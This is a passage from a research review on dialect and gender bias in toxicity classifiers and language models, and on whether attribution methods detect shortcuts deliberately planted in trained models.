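| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | 1.03% | −0.19%* | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45%* | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47%* | 2.85% |

The phrases made a significant difference in all eight cases, while names and pronouns did so in only four. Removing names and pronouns would probably not reduce the gap for GPT-4o-mini at all. The senior expert's instructions mentioned training in fairness, but the phrases affected three of the four models at least as much in that role.

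Keita and colleagues gave every male version male-coded phrases and every female version female-coded ones, so these percentages do not estimate the gap in real applications, where men and women overlap in the phrases they use. If 60% of men and 40% of women used the male-coded phrases and everyone else used the female-coded ones, an effect of 2.5% would produce an average gap of 0.5%. The phrases may also carry information about the job, since a technical lead and a people manager can do different work for different pay. Predicting the gap in practice would require knowing how often men and women with the same job use such phrases, and the studies of real CVs have not yet separated the effect of the job from that of the wording.

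## Dialect and race in the detection of abusive language

Differences in wording between CVs may reflect differences in the work people do. Similarly, people who tweet in different dialects may also swear at different rates or talk about different things. Most research on dialect and abuse detection concerns African American English (AAE), which has its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Classifiers trained on human-labelled tweets flag AAE roughly twice as often as the English more typical of white Americans. It is harder to say how much of this gap consists of mistakes and which features of the dialect cause it.

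### How researchers infer dialect

Twitter accounts don't usually state their owner's race, so nearly all of these studies rely on a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They matched 59.2 million American tweets, the same collection that DIAL came from, to census areas of typically 600 to 3,000 people. For each of the 2.8 million users, they averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user tweeted from. The model learns a separate set of word frequencies for each of these four groups. It assigns each word w in a tweet to group k with a probability proportional to

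φ(k, w) × [N(k) + α π(k)]

where φ(k, w) is the frequency of w in group k's language, N(k) is the number of other words in the tweet that the model has assigned to group k, π(k) is the group's share of the residents, and α is 10. The neighbourhood therefore counts as much as ten words of text. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still come out as white-aligned if its wording points that way.

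The model identifies African American English (AAE) well. Of 31 spellings that linguists had linked to AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the language the model classed as Black-aligned as in the rest, and "sholl" (for "sure") was about 1,800 times as common. Constructions such as the habitual "be" in "I be tripping" were 9 to 14 times as common in tweets by Black-aligned users as in tweets by white-aligned users.

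Dialect is an imperfect indicator of race. Blodgett and colleagues note that some African Americans don't speak African American English and some of its speakers aren't African American, and they describe the census figures as only a rough proxy. The method is also partly circular when used to study abusive language. If a swear word is more common in Black neighbourhoods, it raises a tweet's dialect score as well as its toxicity score. Huang and colleagues inferred race from profile photos to avoid this problem.

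### False positives and self-reported race

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two datasets widely used in this literature. The Davidson dataset has 24,783 tweets, which its creators found by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon. The Founta dataset has almost 100,000 tweets and relies less on keywords. Crowdworkers labelled both. A tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta dataset (0.36). The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker (−0.06 in Davidson and 0.14 in Founta).

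Sap and colleagues then trained a recurrent network with attention on each dataset. They measured false positives on held-out tweets and applied the networks to two collections without toxicity labels. One has 56 million tweets with inferred dialect. The other has 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants who reported their race, 3,184 as white and 374 as African American. All figures in the table are percentages.

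| Training data and label | False positives, AAE / white-aligned | Average probability of the label, AAE / white-aligned | Average probability of the label, African American / white (self-reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 46.3 / 9.0 | 38.7 / 18.5 | 20.0 / 13.5 |
| Founta, "abusive" | 26.0 / 4.5 | 24.6 / 11.4 | 10.8 / 7.4 |

The Davidson network was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). It wrongly called 46.3% of harmless AAE tweets "offensive" but misclassified only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so harmless tweets made up at most 5.7/46.3, or about 12%, of the AAE tweets in the test data. The network could score well by treating AAE as a sign of offensiveness, as in the marker-word example.

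The results on the unlabelled collections show differences in how often classifiers flag tweets, not how often they are wrong, so to infer bias Sap and colleagues have to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups. Their often-repeated finding that classifiers flag some tweets "up to two times" as often applies to inferred dialect, while the ratio for self-reported race is about 1.5. A smaller ratio is unsurprising, because the correlation between a tweet's AAE score and its author's self-reported race was only 0.21.

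A stronger model didn't remove the gap. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on the Founta dataset and tested it on 12,000 of the survey participants' tweets. The model flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors. Huang and colleagues found a much smaller gap between white and nonwhite authors. The datasets differ too much to compare directly, but results for a dialect probably overstate the effect on a racial group as a whole.

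### Telling annotators about the dialect

Some of the association between AAE and offensiveness comes from the annotators. Sap and colleagues split crowdworkers into three groups to label 1,351 tweets. A control group of 110 saw only the tweet, 143 saw the tweet and its inferred dialect, and 81 saw the tweet and its author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers were white.

In the control group, workers said 42.5% of the time that an AAE tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they knew the likely race. They found AAE tweets personally offensive 26.9% of the time in the control group, 23.2% when they knew the dialect and 18.0% when they knew the likely race, and only the drop for race was statistically significant.

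The extra instructions also told workers that certain words, such as the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE. Some workers may simply have followed this advice or tried not to seem prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author, but not which labels are correct. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites later research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

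If the original labels mark AAE text as abusive too often, the false positive rates in the table are probably too low, because the test labels have the same bias.

### Five datasets and two words

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the disparity was specific to a few datasets. They trained a logistic regression on each of five datasets: the Davidson and Founta datasets, one by Waseem and Hovy (16,849 tweets), one that Waseem had activists label (6,909) and one by Golbeck's team (20,360). The classifiers used words and short phrases without pretrained embeddings, so embeddings can't have introduced the bias. They then compared the classifiers' predictions on 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote Black-aligned language with those on 14.5 million tweets by users who mostly wrote white-aligned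 language.

| Training data | Predicted label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
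| Founta | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

"Racism" in the Waseem and Hovy data was the only label assigned significantly more often to white-aligned tweets, and the classifier rarely assigned it. The activists' labels also produced a gap. The result for spam is curious because swearing is unlikely to explain it.

To find out how much of the gap came from particular words, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", and again on tweets containing "b*tch". The "-a" form appears in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier labelled 91.2% and 93.0% of these as hate speech. Tweets with this word therefore contribute

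0.0225 × 91.2 = 2.05 points to the Black-aligned rate of 11.1%, and

0.0015 × 93.0 = 0.14 points to the white-aligned rate of 6.1%.

That is 1.9 points, or 38%, of the 5-point gap between the two rates. Among the remaining tweets, the ratio would be about 1.55 instead of 1.8. By the same calculation, the two words together account for at most about 1.3 of the 9.8 points for "abusive".

Sap and colleagues found a similar pattern in the labels themselves. Leaving out tweets with the "-a" form lowered the correlation between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta dataset from 0.14 to 0.05, but slightly raised the correlation with "abusive". No other single word made much difference to any of the correlations. The link between AAE and hate speech thus depends heavily on one word, whereas many words contribute to the link with milder abuse.

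Word attributions could easily identify the "-a" form. In a logistic regression, a word's exact contribution to the score is its weight times its value in the text, and this word and its plural had the largest weights for "hateful". But these contributions alone wouldn't reveal the disparity, which arises because one group uses the word fifteen times as often as the other.

The Founta classifier sometimes treated tweets containing the same word differently. It labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets with "b*tch" as hate speech, but only 2.7% of white-aligned ones. The difference must come from the surrounding words, which could include the "-a" form again if the two words often appear together.

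### Swearing or grammar?

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effect of AAE grammar from that of swear words. They fine-tuned one BERT classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on part of the Founta dataset, then applied both to 50,000 tweets with an AAE probability of at least 0.9. They replaced swear words with milder ones in about 6,000 of the tweets, so that "Brittany dry ass" became "Brittany dry butt".

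The replacement reduced the share of these tweets that the Davidson model labelled hateful or offensive from 98.6% to 66.0%, and the share that the Founta model labelled hateful or abusive from 95.7% to 56.5%. *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, a replication by Bose, Pandey and Fund, confirmed that replacing swear words reduces such labels but found that the size of the effect depends strongly on the choice of replacements.

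The Davidson model still flagged 66.0% of the edited tweets, which is high. Harris and colleagues checked 50 of them and found that 78% had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. Even if the model flagged all of the other 22%, it must have flagged (66 − 22)/78, or more than half, of the successfully edited ones. Swearing is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the racial gap is due to swearing, because it included no white-aligned tweets, which would presumably also look less offensive without swear words.

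To study grammar, Harris and colleagues listed phrases such as "finna", "he be" and "don't never" in four categories. The Davidson model labelled 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets as offensive. For each of the three larger categories, it labelled between 27.9% and 28.7% of the tweets containing a listed phrase as offensive. Harris and colleagues concluded that these grammatical features have little effect.

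However, every tweet in the comparison was already strongly AAE, and those without a listed phrase could have had other dialect features. The result shows that "finna" doesn't make an AAE tweet look worse than other AAE tweets. Testing whether the grammar matters would require rewriting the same tweets in standard grammar, as Harris and colleagues suggest. Resende and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, instead used statistical controls for parts of speech, word categories and meaning. They compared six tools on text from Twitter, YouTube and spoken interviews, and most were biased against AAE in most settings.

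Word scores are least useful for detecting a classifier's reaction to grammar. AAE allows "They walking too fast" where standard English has "They are walking too fast". If a classifier reacts to the missing "are", there is no word to score, so the effect will appear in the scores for "they" or "walking", neither of which suggests dialect. Habitual "be" can be scored, but "be" is also common in standard English, so its average score over a dataset would mix the two uses. Comparing the classifier's output on the AAE and standard English versions of a sentence avoids both problems.

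### Reclaimed slurs

African Americans often use the "-a" form of the n-word to address or refer to friends, but the same word from an outsider can be an attack. The word names a group and also carries information about who is writing. Deleting it from every text would hide real attacks as well as friendly uses.

Researchers disagree about how to label tweets containing this word. Davidson and colleagues added the category "offensive" to their dataset partly so that annotators wouldn't have to call such tweets hate speech. They report that Waseem and others objected that a word in everyday use among AAE speakers shouldn't count as offensive at all. Davidson and colleagues accept that African Americans shouldn't be penalised for using it, but ask what a moderator should do when a white user says it about a Black user. A classifier that sees only the text can't reliably tell these uses apart.

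Existing labelled data may contain too few harmless examples for a classifier to learn from. Zhou and colleagues put slurs, including reclaimed ones, in a separate category and reported a false positive rate of 85.7% for tweets containing them. Their figures for several models are consistent with only 14 of the 553 test tweets in this category being non-toxic, so the rate is very uncertain. The small number also implies that annotators had labelled about 97% of these tweets toxic.

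HateCheck, a set of test sentences by Röttger and others, includes matched cases such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that four systems correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The same systems classified harmless profanity almost perfectly, so they must have learned that ordinary swear words can be friendly.

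A high score for "queer" can correctly identify what the classifier used, but it can't show that the classifier is wrong to rely on the word, which could score just as high in a harmless sentence as in a real attack. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied Shapley values to a RoBERTa toxicity classifier and found that some false positives depended on a single trigger word. They identified these mistakes by comparing the predictions with human labels, but the labels for reclaimed slurs are disputed.

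### The same meaning in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, made the comparison that is missing from the studies of grammar. They borrowed it from sociolinguistics, where researchers play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Their version for language models is called matched guise probing:

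1. Take an AAE tweet, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation into standard English, which begins "I am so happy".
2. Put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be".
3. Compare the probabilities that the model gives to continuations such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

They used 2,019 such pairs and unrelated tweets in the two dialects to test 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. AAE made the models more likely to choose negative adjectives. For the older models, the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among Americans' top five stereotypes of African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers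 and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features separately, including habitual "be", a missing "is" or "are", and "-in" for "-ing". Each feature produced a measurable stereotype, and texts with more of them produced stronger stereotypes. Other dialects and texts with random errors didn't have the same effect, so a general bias against non-standard English can't fully explain the results.

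These findings are compatible with those on hate speech, because Harris and colleagues compared AAE tweets with one another, while Hofmann and colleagues compared AAE with standard English. A model might also rate a speaker less favorably without classifying the text as abusive. The trials are far from any realistic use, so the 6.6-point difference in convictions is evidence of prejudice but doesn't show how large its effect would be in court.

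GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, expressed more favourable views than GPT-3 when asked about African Americans directly, but its stereotypes about AAE speakers were no weaker. *Rejected Dialects* suggests a possible reason in its study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during this kind of training. Their agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American texts than for mainstream white English, and they often scored the mainstream version higher. A developer who relies on these scores could strengthen the bias without noticing.

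Newer language models still have this problem. In the 2026 study of text annotation described earlier, models from nine organisations all classified AAE less favourably. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, larger models were better at processing AAE but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers.

### Moderation systems in use

Outsiders can test some commercial systems by sending them text. In 2018, Sap and colleagues tested Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's parent company. At the time, Perspective used a convolutional network. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless. Yet its scores on the survey participants' tweets had a correlation of only 0.04 with African American authorship, so a system can make large errors on particular phrases and still show a small average difference between racial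 groups.

Two of the four systems in the HateCheck results were commercial moderation services, and they did worst on reclaimed slurs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also describes an audit in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. The auditors attributed this to friendly mock insults, which the scorer couldn't recognise from individual tweets.

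Some newer moderation systems are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is harmful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested two current guard models and three other open systems in eleven languages. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the systems were worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but were still close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. These tests compare languages, not dialects of English, so they can't show whether guard models treat AAE more fairly than older classifiers did.

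The same tests show that looking only at false positives can mislead. A system that can barely process a language may flag very little of it, and so appear to treat its speakers well while leaving them unprotected from abuse. An audit for bias against AAE speakers should therefore also include real abuse written in the dialect.

A toxicity score is only one part of a platform's decision. Outside auditors usually can't see the cut-off, whether a person reviewed the post, or what happened on appeal. Harris and colleagues note that Twitter didn't disclose how it identified hate speech. They could collect only tweets that were still online, so their sample would miss any that the platform had wrongly removed. Auditors who write their own matched sentences don't have this problem, but they learn only how the score changes, not whether the platform would have removed the post.

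## Tests of attribution methods on models with known shortcuts

With a real moderation classifier, nobody has an independent record of which words determined a prediction. If one attribution method ranks "goin" first and another ranks it tenth, either could be right. Researchers can test attribution methods by planting a shortcut in a model. They add to the training data a feature that determines the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether an attribution method ranks it first.

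### Planted words in reviews and comments

Bastings and colleagues planted invented tokens in two collections of film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The texts in one film collection, SST2, average 20 tokens, and those in the other, IMDB, are about ten times as long. Call the invented tokens P and N. There were three types of shortcut:

- Single token: the text contains either P or N, which determines the label.
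- Token in context: P or N determines the label, but only if another invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both P and N, and whichever comes first determines the label.

To make a synthetic example, they took a random text from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token would be informative alone.

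They trained an LSTM and a BERT classifier on each enlarged dataset. All of these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new synthetic texts, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The ordinary words didn't help predict these labels, so the accurate classifiers must have used the planted tokens. Training on the enlarged datasets hardly changed accuracy on ordinary texts.

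Bastings and colleagues measured success by precision at k and mean rank. Precision at k is the share of the k planted tokens that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is 1 or 2 depending on the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The table gives precision averaged over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, then precision on the toxicity data alone for each shortcut, in the order single token / token in context / ordered pair.

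| Method | LSTM, average | BERT, average | LSTM, toxicity | BERT, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient mean | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
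| Integrated gradients, "unknown word" (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 0.84 | 0.66 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |

The gradient norm is almost perfect for BERT but one of the worst methods for the LSTM. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is the best method in the table for the LSTM but fails on BERT. Only LIME does fairly well on both. A method that finds single tokens may not find pairs. Gradient times input always ranks the LSTM's single planted token first, but its precision falls to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut on the IMDB reviews.

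Mean rank shows how serious these failures are. For the LSTM on toxic comments, the gradient norm's precision was only 0.37, but the planted token's mean rank was 2, so a reader of the top few words would usually have found it. With the two-token shortcuts, precision was close to 0.5, and the mean rank was 26 for the token in context and 13 for the ordered pair. This suggests that the gradient norm typically found one of the two tokens and ranked the other far down the list.

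### Why the best method depends on the model

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, giving the gradient a more direct route back to the words. That may explain why the gradient norm works so well on BERT, but not why gradient times input, which uses the same gradients, works so badly.

The mean ranks suggest that the problem is the sign. In the IMDB reviews, gradient times input ranked BERT's single planted token first 59% of the time, with a mean rank of 106. A random ordering gave a mean rank of 120, which implies about 240 tokens per review. If the planted token came last whenever it didn't come first, its mean rank would be

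0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 240 = 99,

which is close to the actual figure. For SST2, the same calculation gives 15, and the actual mean rank was 17. Gradient times input therefore probably detected the token nearly every time but often gave it the wrong sign. Ranking by absolute score would have avoided most of these errors, but a bias audit needs the sign.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Pezeshkpour's team reported 12–13% accuracy for finding single planted words in SST2, which Bastings and colleagues blame on using the gradient mean. With integrated gradients on BERT, precision for the single token in IMDB reviews was 0.99 with a mask baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. On SST2, padding was the best of the three. Using probabilities instead of logits lowered the mask baseline's precision on single tokens in toxic comments from 0.70 to 0.28.

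These figures all come from a single training run per classifier, so small differences mean little. The test also checks only whether the planted tokens come first, not whether the rest of the ranking is right. The gradient norm could be excellent at finding a decisive token and still give a harmless word like "smart" almost the same score as "woman", as it did in Attanasio and colleagues' example.

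### Real names as shortcuts in a language model

Real shortcuts are seldom perfectly reliable. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but when the researchers put them into test reviews with the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points. Even when the names were in 0.1% of reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points. A rare and imperfect marker can therefore affect predictions, which matters for dialect spellings that only a few authors use.

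Eshuijs and colleagues then compared each method's scores for a shortcut name with its scores for a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Their own method, head-based token attribution, separated them about as well as LIME by one measure and better by another. It selects the attention heads whose output most favours one label, then scores each token by how much information about the label those heads take from it. It needs one run of the model per text, while LIME needed 3,000. The comparison used absolute scores, so it doesn't show whether the methods would have identified which label a name favoured.

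### When nobody knows what to look for

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they had planted and looked at texts that contained it, but an auditor may not know which feature to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

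To check whether a model relied on a signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model "spurious" if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the signal's class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. They made heatmaps for both kinds of model using gradients, integrated gradients and two other gradient-based methods. They compared the heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images.

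When a spurious model saw an image with the tag, the similarity between its heatmap and one highlighting only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across methods and datasets. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35. The methods were thus much better at finding a visible signal in a known place than a diffuse one, even though both kinds of model had passed the same test for reliance on their shortcut.

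The heatmaps often highlighted the tag even for normal models, which did not rely on it. On images with the tag, these models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the map highlighting only the tag. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the spurious model. A highlighted tag was therefore no evidence that a model relied on it.

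To simulate an unknown signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal models on images without the tag. They concluded that the heatmaps wouldn't reliably alert anyone to the problem. For three of the four methods, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But that difference is hard to interpret, because two normal models trained from different starting points might differ just as much.

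The accompanying experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, is easier to interpret. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with some kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. Only some were told about possible spurious signals. For models that relied on such a signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not participants had been told. Heatmaps seem to have made people less confident in a faulty model without leading them to reject it.

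The only median below 3 was 2, for participants who knew about the signals and used TCAV. This method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, so participants who knew what to look for could test for it directly, which helped them. Knowing about the signals did not change the median for participants who used heatmaps.

### Which of these results apply to text?

The similarity figures don't apply to text, because text has no equivalent of a blurred photograph. Words are also easier to inspect than pixels. If an invented token came first in thousands of rankings, someone would probably notice it even without suspecting a shortcut, but they could much more easily overlook an ordinary word such as "assist".

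Adebayo and colleagues' practical advice does carry over to dialect. They recommend computing attributions on inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the class it is thought to favour. Here, that means choosing tweets that contain "goin" and scoring their words for "toxic", rather than averaging scores over a random sample where that spelling is rare. A ranking for texts without dialect markers can't show how the classifier responds to them.

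Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested for false alarms in text, images and tables. They added a feature to the test data, such as the extra word "peach" in a text, that was correlated with the model's output but had not been available as a clue during training. They report that LIME and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, tend to wrongly credit such features.

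If removing "peach" never changed the classifier's output, the word's occlusion score and exact Shapley value would both be zero, however strongly it was correlated with the output. Its LIME weight would also be zero, apart from errors in fitting the linear model. A non-zero score therefore means either that the approximation is poor, which is a false alarm, or that the classifier does react to the unfamiliar word. Deleting the word and running the classifier again can distinguish the two.

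A benchmark can also score an attribution as wrong when the model does rely on the highlighted word. For *GECOBench* (2024), Wilming, Schulze and colleagues wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. They counted an attribution as correct if it highlighted the words that differed between versions. Attributions came closer to this standard when the researchers also fine-tuned or retrained BERT's embedding layers, even though they kept classification accuracy about the same.

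If an attribution method highlights "heart" in that sentence, the highlight may be an error, or it may be faithful because BERT learned to associate "heart" with women in pretraining. Wilming and colleagues designed the benchmark partly to reveal associations left over from pretraining, so they don't expect every faithful method to score perfectly. The highlight on "heart" could be the most useful part of the result for an auditor, if changing the word also changes the prediction.

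### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute Adebayo and colleagues' pessimism about unknown signals. They first showed that the similarity measures can be misleading. In their test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, and a perfect heatmap scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities close to zero between random images, so scores evidently depend on how the images are prepared. A score of 0.65 is therefore hard to judge without the score for random heatmaps prepared the same way.

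Their alternative is to train another classifier to detect faulty models from their explanations:

1. Train 100 image classifiers that rely on a planted signal and 100 that don't.
2. Make explanations for 70 classifiers of each kind, and train a detector to tell from an explanation which kind of classifier produced it.
3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 60 classifiers.

The explainer divergence score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cardozo and colleagues planted three kinds of signal in two datasets of simple shapes: a small square, a stripe, and noise across the whole image. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the scores were 0.80, 0.83 and 0.72 on one dataset, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. On the second dataset, the detector was at least 98% accurate even for images that didn't contain the signal or belong to its class,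 although people can see nothing unusual in those images' heatmaps.

These results show that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people can't see by looking at them. They don't quite show that someone could detect an unknown shortcut. The detector learned from dozens of models with the same planted signal, so its builders had to know the signal in advance. To apply this approach to dialect, a researcher would need many classifiers known to rely on dialect and many known not to. Anyone who could verify which classifiers rely on dialect would already have the texts needed to test a new one directly.

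The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person could spot the problem, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanation contained any sign of it. An audit that shows a reader a list of highlighted words is closer to Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

### Cues spread over a whole text

Planted tokens are easy for attribution methods to find because one or two positions contain all the evidence for the label. A dialect or a style consists of many small cues, and even a perfect attribution method may rank none of them near the top. Suppose a tweet contains one insult that adds 1 to the log-odds of "abusive" and ten dialect features that add 0.2 each. The insult correctly ranks first, but removing it would divide the odds by about 2.7 (e¹), while rewriting all ten dialect features would divide them by about 7.4 (e²).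 A reader who saw only the top words could wrongly conclude that the insult mattered more than the dialect. Adding up the ten scores would correct this, but only if the reader already knew which features to add.

Classifiers do learn such diffuse cues. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), Zhou, Tang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite Yelp reviews in a formal or casual style. In the training data, the share of formal reviews rose in steps from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star ones. They tested BERT on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed. For comparison, they added the word "honestly" in the same proportions, and linked ratings to the styles of Shakespeare and Hemingway.

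| Planted cue in Yelp reviews | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| One of 15 phrases meaning "honestly" | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Name of a country or a city | 65.0% | 38.1% |
| Formal or casual style | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | 60.4% | 33.3% |

Reversing the authors' styles reduced accuracy as much as reversing the single word did. Larger language models were not reliably more robust. A language model produced the styles by rewriting text, so they may be more uniform, and therefore easier to learn, than a real dialect.

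The result for countries and cities shows another problem with word rankings. None of the place names in the test reviews had appeared in the planted sentences during training, so BERT must have learned to distinguish countries from cities in general. Even if an attribution method highlighted the right word in every review, each name would be too rare to stand out in a ranking over the whole dataset. A ranking could also fail to show that a classifier had learned to recognise a family of dialect spellings. Zhou, Tang and colleagues showed that classifiers use style, but they didn't test whether any attribution method would reveal it.

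*Layer-wise Target Propagation* compares attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the input tokens that each method ranks highest. On its combined measure of faithfulness, integrated gradients scored 61.6 on a question-answering dataset and 11.1 on IMDB reviews, where sentiment is spread over many words. Gradient times input fell from 29.2 to 1.7. Part of each drop is unavoidable, since masking a few words can't change the answer much if dozens of others support it. But the paper's own method kept a large lead on the reviews, which suggests that the older methods also ranked the words badly.

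Language models can also move information away from the words it came from. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that if GPT-2 uses a whole sentence, it may gather information about the label at the final full stop. Their method would then attribute the prediction to the full stop, and an auditor who saw that ranking would have no reason to suspect that dialect had influenced the prediction.

A missing word is even harder for attribution methods to detect. Xie (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, examined attributions to a language model's internal features instead of to words. The attributions identified the affected features with an AUC of 0.79 when pairs of texts differed by an inserted sentiment cue, but only 0.52, barely above chance, when they differed by a deletion. The missing "are" in "They walking too fast" is also a deletion, although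 Xie tested sentiment and not grammar. Xie also found that attribution methods often agreed with one another but poorly matched measured effects, so relying on a consensus of three methods wouldn't solve the problem.

### Searching for shortcuts without attributions

An auditor who doesn't know which shortcuts to look for can find candidates in other ways. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked a language model to read training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a text. They kept the patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language model edit texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured how the classifier's probabilities changed.

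They applied this test to a dataset in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. In two sentiment datasets, none of the patterns passed the test. An association in the training data is a reason to test a classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the pattern.

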